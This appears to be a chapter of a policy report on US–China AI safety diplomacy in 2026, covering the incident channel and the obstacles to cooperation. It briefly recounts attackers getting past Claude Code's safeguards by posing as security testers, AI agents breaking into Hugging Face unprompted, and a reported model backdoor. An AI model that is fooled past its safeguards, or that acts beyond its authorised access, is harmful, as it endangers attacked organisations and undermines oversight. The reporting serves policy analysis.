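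Bessent told CNBC in an interview broadcast on 14 May that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".

This is the clearest statement by a senior official of either country that the shared threat from non-state actors was a reason to negotiate. But it is unclear what Bessent thought the two sides had agreed to. A protocol can be a signed agreement, like the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, or just a set of procedures. His mention of best practices suggests the looser meaning. He also did not explain how non-state actors might get hold of a model. If he meant by stealing a closed model such as Mythos, China could sign up without changing much. If he meant by downloading a model that is open to anyone, the protocol would have threatened the business of China's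 leading AI companies.

Trump was vaguer when Fox News asked him whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, answering, "That could be." He said it was hard to propose guardrails to a competitor, then added that "we want to have some guardrails".

China confirmed less than Bessent had announced. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the two presidents had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. He did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, so the public record of the Beijing summit consisted of two American interviews and Guo's answer at a press briefing.

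Bessent may have made it harder for China to confirm the protocol. In the same interview, he said he did not think China would be discussing AI with the United States if China were ahead. He also promised to "put in U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and "roll those out to the world". China was demanding an equal share in decisions, so it could hardly endorse that description in public, even if it liked the idea of a protocol.

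### A first session inside the trade talks

It took four months to hold the first session. In early September, sources briefed on the plans told Reuters that the US hoped to cooperate with China on monitoring cyberattacks carried out by AI (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). The Americans had suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. They also intended to complain about Chinese companies copying American models.

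Of the reported American proposals, this one came closest to common safeguards against misuse. It would have suited companies with closed models better than companies that publish their models' weights.

The Chinese kept stressing how important the talks were and wanted them to be one of the main results of the coming summit in Washington. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that they were also concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. A blog affiliated with Chinese state media insisted that any limits on frontier models should apply equally to both countries.

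That same week, China signed the Carolina Principles, a text meant to discourage AI-specific rules, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, even though it wanted more American regulation. The G20 is a group of 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union, and the United States chaired it in 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, on the sidelines and called the meeting "great", but neither has said what they discussed.

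Both governments were reluctant to commit to a date. The Treasury said the two sides "may meet in October". On 7 September, Chinese spokeswoman Mao Ning would say only that they were in communication about AI (邵 and 冯, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*).

The session took place in New York on 20 September, four days before the presidents met. The two governments discussed AI during their eighth round of trade consultations, although Reuters' sources had expected talks devoted entirely to AI. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one, which also included the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the trade talks at some length and covers AI in a single sentence at the end.

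China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the ministry said the consultations covered tariff reductions and new councils on trade and investment, among other subjects, and had led to "multiple points of consensus". It did not connect any of those points with AI. Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) says the officials discussed creating a channel for communicating about AI.

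Putting AI in the trade talks had an advantage, because He and Bessent already met regularly and could speak for their presidents. It also meant that tariff negotiators were discussing what AI agents might do to a power grid. Reuters' sources had thought Kratsios and Yin might attend, but Xinhua named neither.

### Washington, September 2026

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments then published separate texts on what he and Trump had agreed. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. China's State Council published the Chinese text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes both texts, which are similar enough that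 officials could have worked from the same draft.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | "established" | agreement on their "establishment" |
| Purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits | to exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
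| Channel for incidents | agreed to establish one | agreed to establish one |

The difference in names comes from Trump, who thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said that Xi had also agreed to use "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept the old term, as did Chinese officials when discussing the talks afterwards. The difference matters little in practice, but it means the White House reported an agreement that China's conduct does not support.

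The difference in dates matters more, because a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. The word "next" implies that both governments counted the New York session as an exchange, although they had only just agreed to set up the dialogue.

Neither text mentions terrorists, criminals or other non-state actors. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) likewise reports only the dialogue, its next round and the incident channel.

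The incident channel had not appeared in writing before, but the idea may have been older. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who now heads the Asia Society, told Chinese state television that the two sides had agreed on it in principle in May. Bessent's protocol and the incident channel may therefore both date from the Beijing summit, but only the channel reached an official text. The channel requires less of each side, because a government can promise to report accidents without changing what its companies sell.

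The fact sheet was much more precise about trade than about AI. China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028, and each country would give better tariff treatment to $30 billion of the other's goods. The passage on AI did not name an office or define an incident. By comparison, American and Soviet representatives signed a memorandum in Geneva to set up their hotline in June 1963, and the line was working by August.

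According to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), China's foreign ministry separately announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The one-page Chinese statement gave few details. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts still valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

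The presidents' remarks in Washington were further apart than their governments' written statements. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Within days, Trump ruled out working with China on AI at all. But on 28 September Guo said China was ready to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue, and repeated that the United Nations should be at the centre of global AI governance, Xinhua reported.

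### What each side wanted from November

The Chinese side had a fairly detailed list of topics for the talks. In early October 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It quotes a person connected with the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

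The account suggested that the two governments first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. It suggested they then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen if one side failed to report. It also called for China to participate fully in discussions of AI and for other countries to have a voice in them.

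The suggestion about failures to report is the most striking because it would make sharing information an obligation, with consequences for not meeting it. But the account is not an official outlet, and Chinese officials have not repeated the proposal under their own names.

Bessent set out American expectations in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He again described the channel as a way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents.

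Both lists include incidents and keeping control of AI. The Chinese list does not include testing, which Bessent raised, and he did not take up the idea of penalties. As far as the newspaper's account shows, in November he also did not repeat his promise of a protocol against non-state actors.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting that year's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), the Chinese side included He Lifeng and the foreign minister, Wang Yi. Bessent attended for the United States.

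There are three versions of what Xi and Trump agreed about AI. In the Chinese account, Xi called for more coordination against AI security risks, and Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua used the American term when reporting Trump's words and the ordinary one for Xi's. The account presents these as the two leaders' remarks and does not list AI among the things they agreed on. They did agree to draw up an action plan for what they call "constructive strategic stability", but the account gives no details of the plan.

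The second version comes from Trump, who said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a short same-day summary, uses "minimum" instead of "joint". "Joint" suggests rules that the two countries would keep together, while "minimum" suggests a low standard that each could meet in its own way. Nobody has described a specific guardrail, so there is little else to interpret besides the wording.

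Bessent gave the third version on CNBC the next day. He said one of the trip's major achievements was Trump and Xi's agreement that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the agreement in two other ways in the same interview, saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

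Some warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile by themselves, because a sailor would react too slowly. A rule requiring human involvement in any military decision would forbid this, while a rule covering only major operations would not. Bessent probably meant the narrower rule, but it leaves unclear what makes an operation major and how much a person has to do to be involved.

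Neither government mentioned the understanding in any written statement released after the talks. According to the Chinese account, Xi said that AI should always stay under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's claim but does not mention armed forces. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that, more than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

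The Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons than the Lima statement but is a much weaker commitment. If an American drone attacked a Chinese ship without a human order, China could cite Bessent's interview, but the United States could reply that it had never promised anything in writing. China could make the same reply with even more justification, since no Chinese official has publicly described such a promise.

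### The November round and the incident channel

It is doubtful whether the dialogue held its November round. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao Ning when it would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and she referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. On 17 November, two days before the presidents met, the governments had still not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, Gilad Abiri's column in the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as set for November and mentioned no meeting.

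A session could have taken place quietly in the last week of the month. More likely, at least the Americans counted Shenzhen as the exchange. Yonhap had interpreted the White House's wording that way in September, and Bessent and He were both in the city. If so, the two sides have not yet held the dialogue separately from a trade negotiation or a summit, and none of the detailed questions on the Chinese list has a public answer.

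The incident channel is in a similar state. Rudd told Chinese state television in early October that he understood the channel was already running. He follows the subject closely and had taken part in semi-official talks in Beijing in late August. But five weeks later Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, though he had good reason to announce a working one.

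EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either government should do after an alert. The two governments may have settled some of this privately, since they would have good reason not to publish a telephone number or a duty officer's name. But companies and police forces need to know what counts as a reportable incident to pass information upward in time, so a secret threshold would be nearly useless.

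The autumn's wave of AI-assisted attacks was an obvious occasion to use the channel. Neither government has publicly reported doing so.

The next chance for progress is the G20 summit in Miami in December. In September the two governments agreed that Trump and Xi would meet there, which would be their fourth summit of the year. Reports of the plan do not mention an AI agenda. The presidents could use the meeting to approve the action plan promised in Shenzhen, or to announce that the incident channel is open. A text on AI misuse from the whole G20 seems less likely, because the American chair had just persuaded the members to discourage new rules.

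### What became of the protocol

As of early December 2026, the protocol that Bessent announced in May does not appear in any text that either government has published, and neither has said that it was abandoned. American officials were still pursuing part of its aim in September, when they proposed that AI companies share information to prevent cyberattacks, but that proposal is not in the Washington texts either.

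China is unlikely to have objected to the protocol's aim. It had been calling for joint action against terrorists' and criminals' use of AI since 2023. In Shenzhen, Xi praised the two countries' cooperation against drugs and telecom fraud, which are crimes committed by non-state actors. In the next sentence, on AI, he mentioned only security risks and human control. He may have meant security risks to include misuse, but he did not say so. If China did resist the protocol, it was more likely because Bessent had presented it as American practice for the world to adopt, or because it might have led to limits on open models.

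Events also drew attention away from misuse. In May officials feared what a criminal might do with Mythos. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any criminal telling them to, and by September officials and experts were talking mostly about incidents and loss of control. Both governments can discuss a malfunction without accusing anyone, but discussing misuse soon raises the question of whose model the attackers used. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American companies to keep their lead.

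The dialogue may still cover parts of the protocol. Bessent hoped to exchange best practices for testing in November, and these could include tests of how much a model would help a hacker or a terrorist. The results could inform decisions about who gets access to the model. The incident channel might also cover misuse, depending on how the two governments define an incident. Bessent has described it as a way for each government to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. If a gang downloaded a Chinese model, ran it on rented chips in a third country and used it to shut down an American hospital, that would arguably be an incident involving a Chinese model. But Beijing could not give a warning, because neither the government nor the company that made the model would know about the attack until the hospital did.

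## What stands in the way of US–China cooperation

Both governments say that humans should control AI and that criminals should not be able to misuse it, yet two and a half years of meetings have produced little beyond a dialogue and a direct line. Several disputes help explain this, but they do not all block the same measures. A dispute that rules out joint police work may not affect a safeguard that each country can adopt by itself.

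### Chips for safety

Linkage means making cooperation on one issue depend on concessions on another. In the usual proposal for AI, the United States would ease its export controls on advanced chips and China would promise stricter safety measures. China has often asked for looser controls as a condition for any talks on AI, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.

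Many Americans reject trading chips for safety promises, partly because China could drop its promises overnight, perhaps unnoticed, and keep using the chips for years. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) explains that Chinese officials, for their part, do not want to depend on American chips, because Washington could exploit that dependence at any time. They would rather put up with weaker Huawei chips for a while.

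Linking AI safety measures to concessions on other issues also rewards delay. If China expects to get chips in exchange for testing whether its models help people make pathogens, it has a reason to put off tests it would otherwise run for its own protection. Bargaining is therefore least suited to the cheapest safeguards, which each country should want regardless of what the other does.

Beijing may stop linking the talks to chips. A Chinese government adviser quoted in the ChinaTechNews article thinks it may no longer need to, because Chinese companies have released so many impressive models since April. Asking for chips had also gained China little. *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (Alper and Khanna, 2026) reports that the Trump administration approved sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China in January 2026, but that in April the commerce secretary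 indicated none had yet shipped.

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the safety talks. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, agrees, although he would tighten the controls and MacCarthy would relax them. McGuire thinks even much stricter controls would not preclude cooperation on safety. This position is easier for the country that has the chips, but events mostly support it. The United States tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen summit, according to BigGo Finance, and Trump and Xi still discussed AI there. Linking the two issues probably rules out a large bargain, such as one in which China limits its open models, but it has not stopped the two governments from talking or from agreeing to report incidents.

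### Earlier cooperation against shared threats

The two countries have worked together against common dangers before, with mixed results.

In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. In September 2015, after newspapers reported that the United States was preparing sanctions, Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to benefit its companies. They also set up ministerial talks on cybercrime and a hotline.

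The agreement seems to have helped for a time. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. But the decline began in 2014, before the agreement, so the indictments or Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces may also have contributed. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), accused China of breaking the agreement.

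Two features of the 2015 US–China cyber agreement matter for AI. It covered only theft for commercial advantage, leaving both governments free to spy on each other. It also followed a US threat of sanctions, which suggests that sanctions and cooperation can go together.

The record on drugs is worse. In August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China suspended cooperation on narcotics, cross-border crime and climate change. Synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, were killing more than 70,000 Americans a year, and Mexican gangs made much of the fentanyl from Chinese chemicals. China has no comparable epidemic, so it lost little by suspending cooperation. Cooperation resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, when the United States also took a Chinese police institute off a trade blacklist, as China had demanded.

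China could suspend talks on AI over Taiwan or any other dispute, as it did with counternarcotics talks in 2022. It would lose more by suspending AI talks, because criminals attack Chinese banks and hospitals too. But if Americans turned out to be much more exposed to AI misuse than Chinese people, Beijing would have the same leverage it has over fentanyl.

A more encouraging case came in late 2018, during the US–China trade war, when Chinese and American specialists helped Nigeria replace the weapons-grade uranium in a Chinese-built research reactor with fuel unusable in a bomb. The old fuel, about a kilogram, went back to China, out of reach of terrorists. Engineers did most of the work, hardly anyone noticed, and neither government could have put much pressure on the other by threatening to stop. Cooperation on AI might last longer if it worked the same way.

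Hotlines have a poor record when relations are bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The new incident channel would be no use in a crisis if one side refused to answer.

### Governments that hack each other

Washington wants China's help against hackers, but the Chinese government also employs hackers, some of whom use AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, for most of the work of breaking into computer networks. They got round its safeguards partly by claiming to be security testers. Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30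 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

Outsiders cannot check that attribution. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) points out that Anthropic did not name the targets or disclose how it had noticed the campaign or identified the hackers. Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence". That is a fair complaint about the published report, though a company has good reason not to tell hackers how it detected them.

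Private contractors make cooperation against non-state hackers harder. In March 2025 the United States charged 12 Chinese nationals, including eight who worked for a company called i-Soon, over a series of hacking attacks. American prosecutors said Chinese security agencies paid i-Soon between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and that the company sometimes hacked targets on its own initiative and then tried to sell what it found. If the prosecutors are right, the United States would be asking China to police hacking contractors whose services its own security agencies buy.

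China makes similar charges against the United States. In Xinhua's *China rejects U.S. groundless accusations on cyberattack* (2025), Lin answered the March indictments by citing two cyberattacks on Chinese high-tech targets that a Chinese agency had exposed the previous December. That August, according to China Daily, another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, compared American complaints about Chinese espionage to "a thief crying 'stop thief'". Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, wrote in September 2026 that "certain countries" could use American AI models to mass-produce cyberweapons. Trump has not really denied the general charge. When a Fox News interviewer raised Chinese hacking in June 2025, he replied, "You don't think we do that to them?"

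State hacking gets in the way most when cooperation involves secrets about software. If American engineers used AI to find a flaw in a program that hospitals in both countries run, and warned Beijing a week before the fix was ready, Chinese spies would have a week to exploit it. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Western researchers have traced how such reports can reach the ministry that runs foreign espionage. The United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep for its own hackers. Neither government can therefore be confident that the other will use an early warning only for defence.

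Joint investigations have the same problem, since explaining how a gang was caught can also show others how to avoid detection. But state hacking hardly affects cooperation on safeguards for public models, because those safeguards do not restrain either country's intelligence services. The 2015 agreement shows that two governments can rule out one kind of hacking while continuing others, at least for a few years.

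### Distillation and Kimi K3

Distillation is training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A company sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones, all without needing the stronger model's weights. Developers often do this with their own models, but the leading American companies forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models.

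On 23 April 2026, three weeks before Trump's trip to Beijing, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, published a memo accusing "foreign entities, principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection. According to Zhou (2026), China's foreign ministry replied the next day that there was no evidence for the charge and urged the United States to stop its technological coercion.

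The dispute became more specific in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Kratsios alleged that the company had built it partly by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies.

China's commerce ministry called this "AI hegemony" and promised to take all necessary measures if the United States substantially harmed Chinese interests. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports the ministry's argument that many American companies had distilled Chinese models themselves and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut them off from Chinese open models. A note accompanying CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation of the statement, points out that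 the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. Both claims can be true, but the ministry's argument that distillation is widespread in China makes its denial harder to believe.

The American case became more detailed in September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in millions of exchanges since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

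Chinese companies quite likely distilled American models, but it is less clear how much this helped them. The agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy. Yet Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, and even ten billion tokens from American models would have been less than 0.1% of that. In the last stages of training, when a model learns to reason or write software, good examples help far more than average text. A small amount of distilled data could therefore still have saved a lot of time, though it could not have replaced the rest of the work.

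The agencies also seem to have got their dates wrong. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek kept updating V3 for the rest of the year, so the error may only be in the period.

Moonshot's best-known defence also depends on dates. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July. However, Anthropic had first released Fable on 9 June and withdrew it a few days later, after the American government restricted foreign access. Xian is right that Moonshot could not have built the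 whole model in 15 days, but it could have added Fable's answers near the end of training, which is closer to what the agencies allege.

Some experts Shen cites also deny that distillation is theft, because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. They may be right about copyright, but the companies would still have broken the models' terms of use.

The dispute harms cooperation against misuse mainly because it involves DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. These companies make open models that criminals might use, so any plan for developers to warn one another about attackers needs them. In September American officials floated such a plan and wanted to use the same talks to complain about distillation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. The three agencies advised American companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected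 distillers. Engineers at Z.ai might reasonably hesitate to trust a warning from a company that had followed this advice.

The two problems overlap in one area, resold access to AI models. According to the agencies, Chinese companies reach American models through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which hide who the customer is. Britain's cybersecurity agency found that hackers were also using illicitly resold access to models. Closing that market would hinder criminals in both countries, but China would have to give up a service its AI companies apparently find useful.

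China may have a security reason to close it anyway. In September Anthropic alleged that some Chinese developers had secretly routed their users' requests to Claude in order to collect the answers. It said those users included members of China's armed forces and people at defence companies, who had typed in weapons plans and sensitive surveillance data. If that is true, Chinese military secrets ended up on an American company's servers.

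The dispute has not blocked the talks so far. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning rejected the September accusations but said in the same briefing that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on AI, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry's harsher complaint about a "computing power monopoly". Less than three weeks later, Wu reports, the two governments still agreed to set up the incident channel. Sanctions on the six companies would be a more serious obstacle, because American developers might then need a lawyer's approval before warning them.

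### Who gets to use Mythos

When Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026, it said the model had found previously unknown software flaws and would not be released to the public. Instead, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. By July the project included 150 organisations in 15 countries, but no Chinese organisations, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. Semafor once described this as a refusal to give "Beijing" access, though the think tank was not necessarily asking on the government's behalf.

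Anthropic's refusal was reasonable, because a model that helps a bank's defenders find security flaws can also help a spy find them, and the company could not have known which it was helping. It soon had little choice anyway, because in June the American government restricted foreign access to both Mythos and Fable. The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable, but in July it still limited the newer Mythos 5 to approved American users. Paul Triolo calls giving Chinese institutions access "politically radioactive" in Washington.

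Exclusion from Project Glasswing leaves China less protected, though probably not by as much as Chinese officials fear. Chinese banks can still install fixes for software that both countries use. But the project's members have little reason to examine software that only Chinese hospitals or power companies use, so those systems could become easy targets for a gang that gets hold of a similar model.

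The exclusion also gives China a good reason to build its own model. The Jerusalem Post reports that Washington worries about a future Chinese model with the abilities of Mythos. MiniMax's announcement of M4 in December suggests that such a model may arrive soon.

Each country now distrusts the other's AI models. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that a Chinese government database of software flaws listed what it described as a backdoor in Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. This distrust makes it harder for either country to offer the other AI tools for defence, even if it wanted to. They can still tell each other about flaws that have already been fixed.

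### Checking what the other side does

Even if both governments wanted to limit dangerous models, they would need to know whether the limits were working. Each might ask whether the other's public models have safeguards, whether its companies run the tests they promised, whether those companies have stronger models that nobody outside has seen, and whether someone is using a version without safeguards. Outsiders can check only the first of these. Satellites can find a data centre and show roughly how much electricity it uses, but they can't show whether its chips are training a weather model or a hacking tool.

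The first check is also easier for Washington than for Beijing. China's open models worry the United States most, but anyone can download one, such as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, and test what it refuses to do. The leading American models are closed, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer them in China. A Chinese institute that wanted to test Claude's safeguards might have to buy access through the transfer stations that American agencies condemn.

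*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. Wagman thinks a pact could provide this confidence without trust, through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The brakes are the difficult part, because no court could make either country apply them. Each country would have to rely on its own ability to notice a violation and respond.

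The more a country gives up by restraining itself, the more confident it needs to be that the other country is doing the same. In the invented example with 100 attackers, the least burdensome safeguards were worth adopting whatever the other country did, so poor verification is no reason to delay them. But it is a serious obstacle to more burdensome promises, such as withholding the weights of a model that a foreign competitor is about to match.

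Cooperating on testing is also difficult because explaining a test may reveal what it was meant to protect. Singer suggests that the two countries discuss how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave before its release. But they should not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from a model, or the specialist knowledge, in fields such as biology, that they feed into it.

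The results can be sensitive too. Suppose the United States told China that an unreleased model had taken over a simulated company network in nine out of ten attempts. The warning would be useful, but the Chinese armed forces would also learn from it what American hackers might soon be able to do. And if China gave American developers its exact test questions, the developers could train their models to pass without making them any safer.

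The two governments could still compare how long they test a model, how skilled their testers are, and whether they turn off its filters first. This would help each side judge the other's results and would reveal little about how to misuse a model. Singer would involve the leading developers in deciding what is safe to share, since they know their products best, while keeping their commercial interests in mind.

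### Congress and the fear of containment

Members of both US parties oppose working with China, and Congress can turn some of that opposition into law, as it has before. Since 2011, annual spending laws have barred NASA and the White House science office from cooperating bilaterally with China, with limited exceptions. That same year, Congress's auditors found that the science office had broken the rule by spending about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials. The restriction does not cover the Treasury, which led the talks in 2026, but it shows how far Congress may go in limiting cooperation.

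Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor in May that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner". The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained several measures to tighten controls. One would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, another would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling, and a third would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

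If Congress took control of chip exports, no president could promise China more chips without congressional approval. That would make it very difficult to trade chips for safety commitments, but officials could still discuss how to test a model.

Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke, whom MacCarthy quotes, thought the Huang scandal had ended "already faint hopes" of cooperation on AI safety, but MacCarthy thought the dialogue would survive. Neither was clearly right, because Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen a week later but nobody has announced a separate round of the dialogue.

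Many people in China suspect that American talk of safety is a pretext for holding their country back. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, the social media account linked to state television, warned before the September talks that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Chen Xia, the columnist quoted by Asia Times, predicted in July that Washington was being friendly only because of the congressional elections in early November, and that its real strategy of containment would become more obvious afterwards. In the week after the elections, the Commerce Department said it was finalising rules to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Chen Xia's prediction looks fairly good, although the Huang scandal may explain the timing equally well.

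Chinese officials have some reason to suspect that American warnings about the dangers of AI are mainly an excuse to hold China back. When Amodei called for a global slowdown of AI development on 12 September, he had already been advocating a ban on selling chipmaking equipment to China and a crackdown on distillation, chip smuggling and remote access to data centres. Chinese state media denounced the slowdown as a ploy. That same month, Bessent said of the Chinese that "they can never get ahead of us".

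But a proposal can suit American interests and still address a real danger. A good test is whether it would also restrain American companies, as a global slowdown would but a ban on equipment sales to China would not. Some Chinese experts have reached similar conclusions for their own reasons. Xue Lan, who heads the Chinese state's expert committee on AI, told state media that models should not be allowed to improve themselves continuously without human involvement.

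China's suspicion is a strong obstacle to one-sided proposals and to limits that would preserve the American lead, but a much weaker one to safeguards against pathogens or bank fraud, which would apply to both countries and leave China free to catch up.

### Experts without authority

Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The people who best understand frontier AI work for companies, universities and specialised safety groups, while governments have the authority to make policy and manage a crisis. An engineer at Moonshot may realise within minutes that a model is behaving dangerously but have no authority to call Washington, and the official who can make the call may not understand the engineer's warning.

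The gap contributed to the failure of the 2024 session, when American technical specialists faced Chinese diplomats. Seth Center, who led the American team, says China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" does not work for a subject as new and changeable as AI. Several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI, so American officials also find it hard to know whom to negotiate with. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University in Beijing thinks the Communist Party might solve this by creating a "leading group", the kind of committee it uses for decisions that involve several agencies.

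Before the September summit, American officials wanted a joint working group whose members had technical knowledge and the authority to negotiate. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University, thought this was unlikely to happen soon and said it "might also need some accident or crisis."

Unofficial talks could supply some of the missing expertise, but they have become harder to hold. China wants more of them, while American officials allege that it sends spies to them. Xiao worries that researchers who take part in good faith may later have trouble travelling or joining academic exchanges. The lack of expertise mostly affects issues that require quick or detailed technical judgement, such as whether an incident is serious. Leaders can agree on a principle without engineers present, as Biden and Xi did in Lima.

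### Are the main obstacles political?

Xiao considers preventing the misuse of AI by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, and argues that the principal obstacles to it are "less technical than political". Experts from many countries already discuss most of the technical issues, Xiao reasons, but the governments lack a minimum of confidence in each other.

The obstacles to simple measures are largely political. Chinese and American companies already know how to train a model to refuse to explain how to make a pathogen, and comparing test procedures requires no scientific breakthrough. But each government distrusts the other's motives and faces criticism at home for cooperating, which has prevented even modest exchanges.

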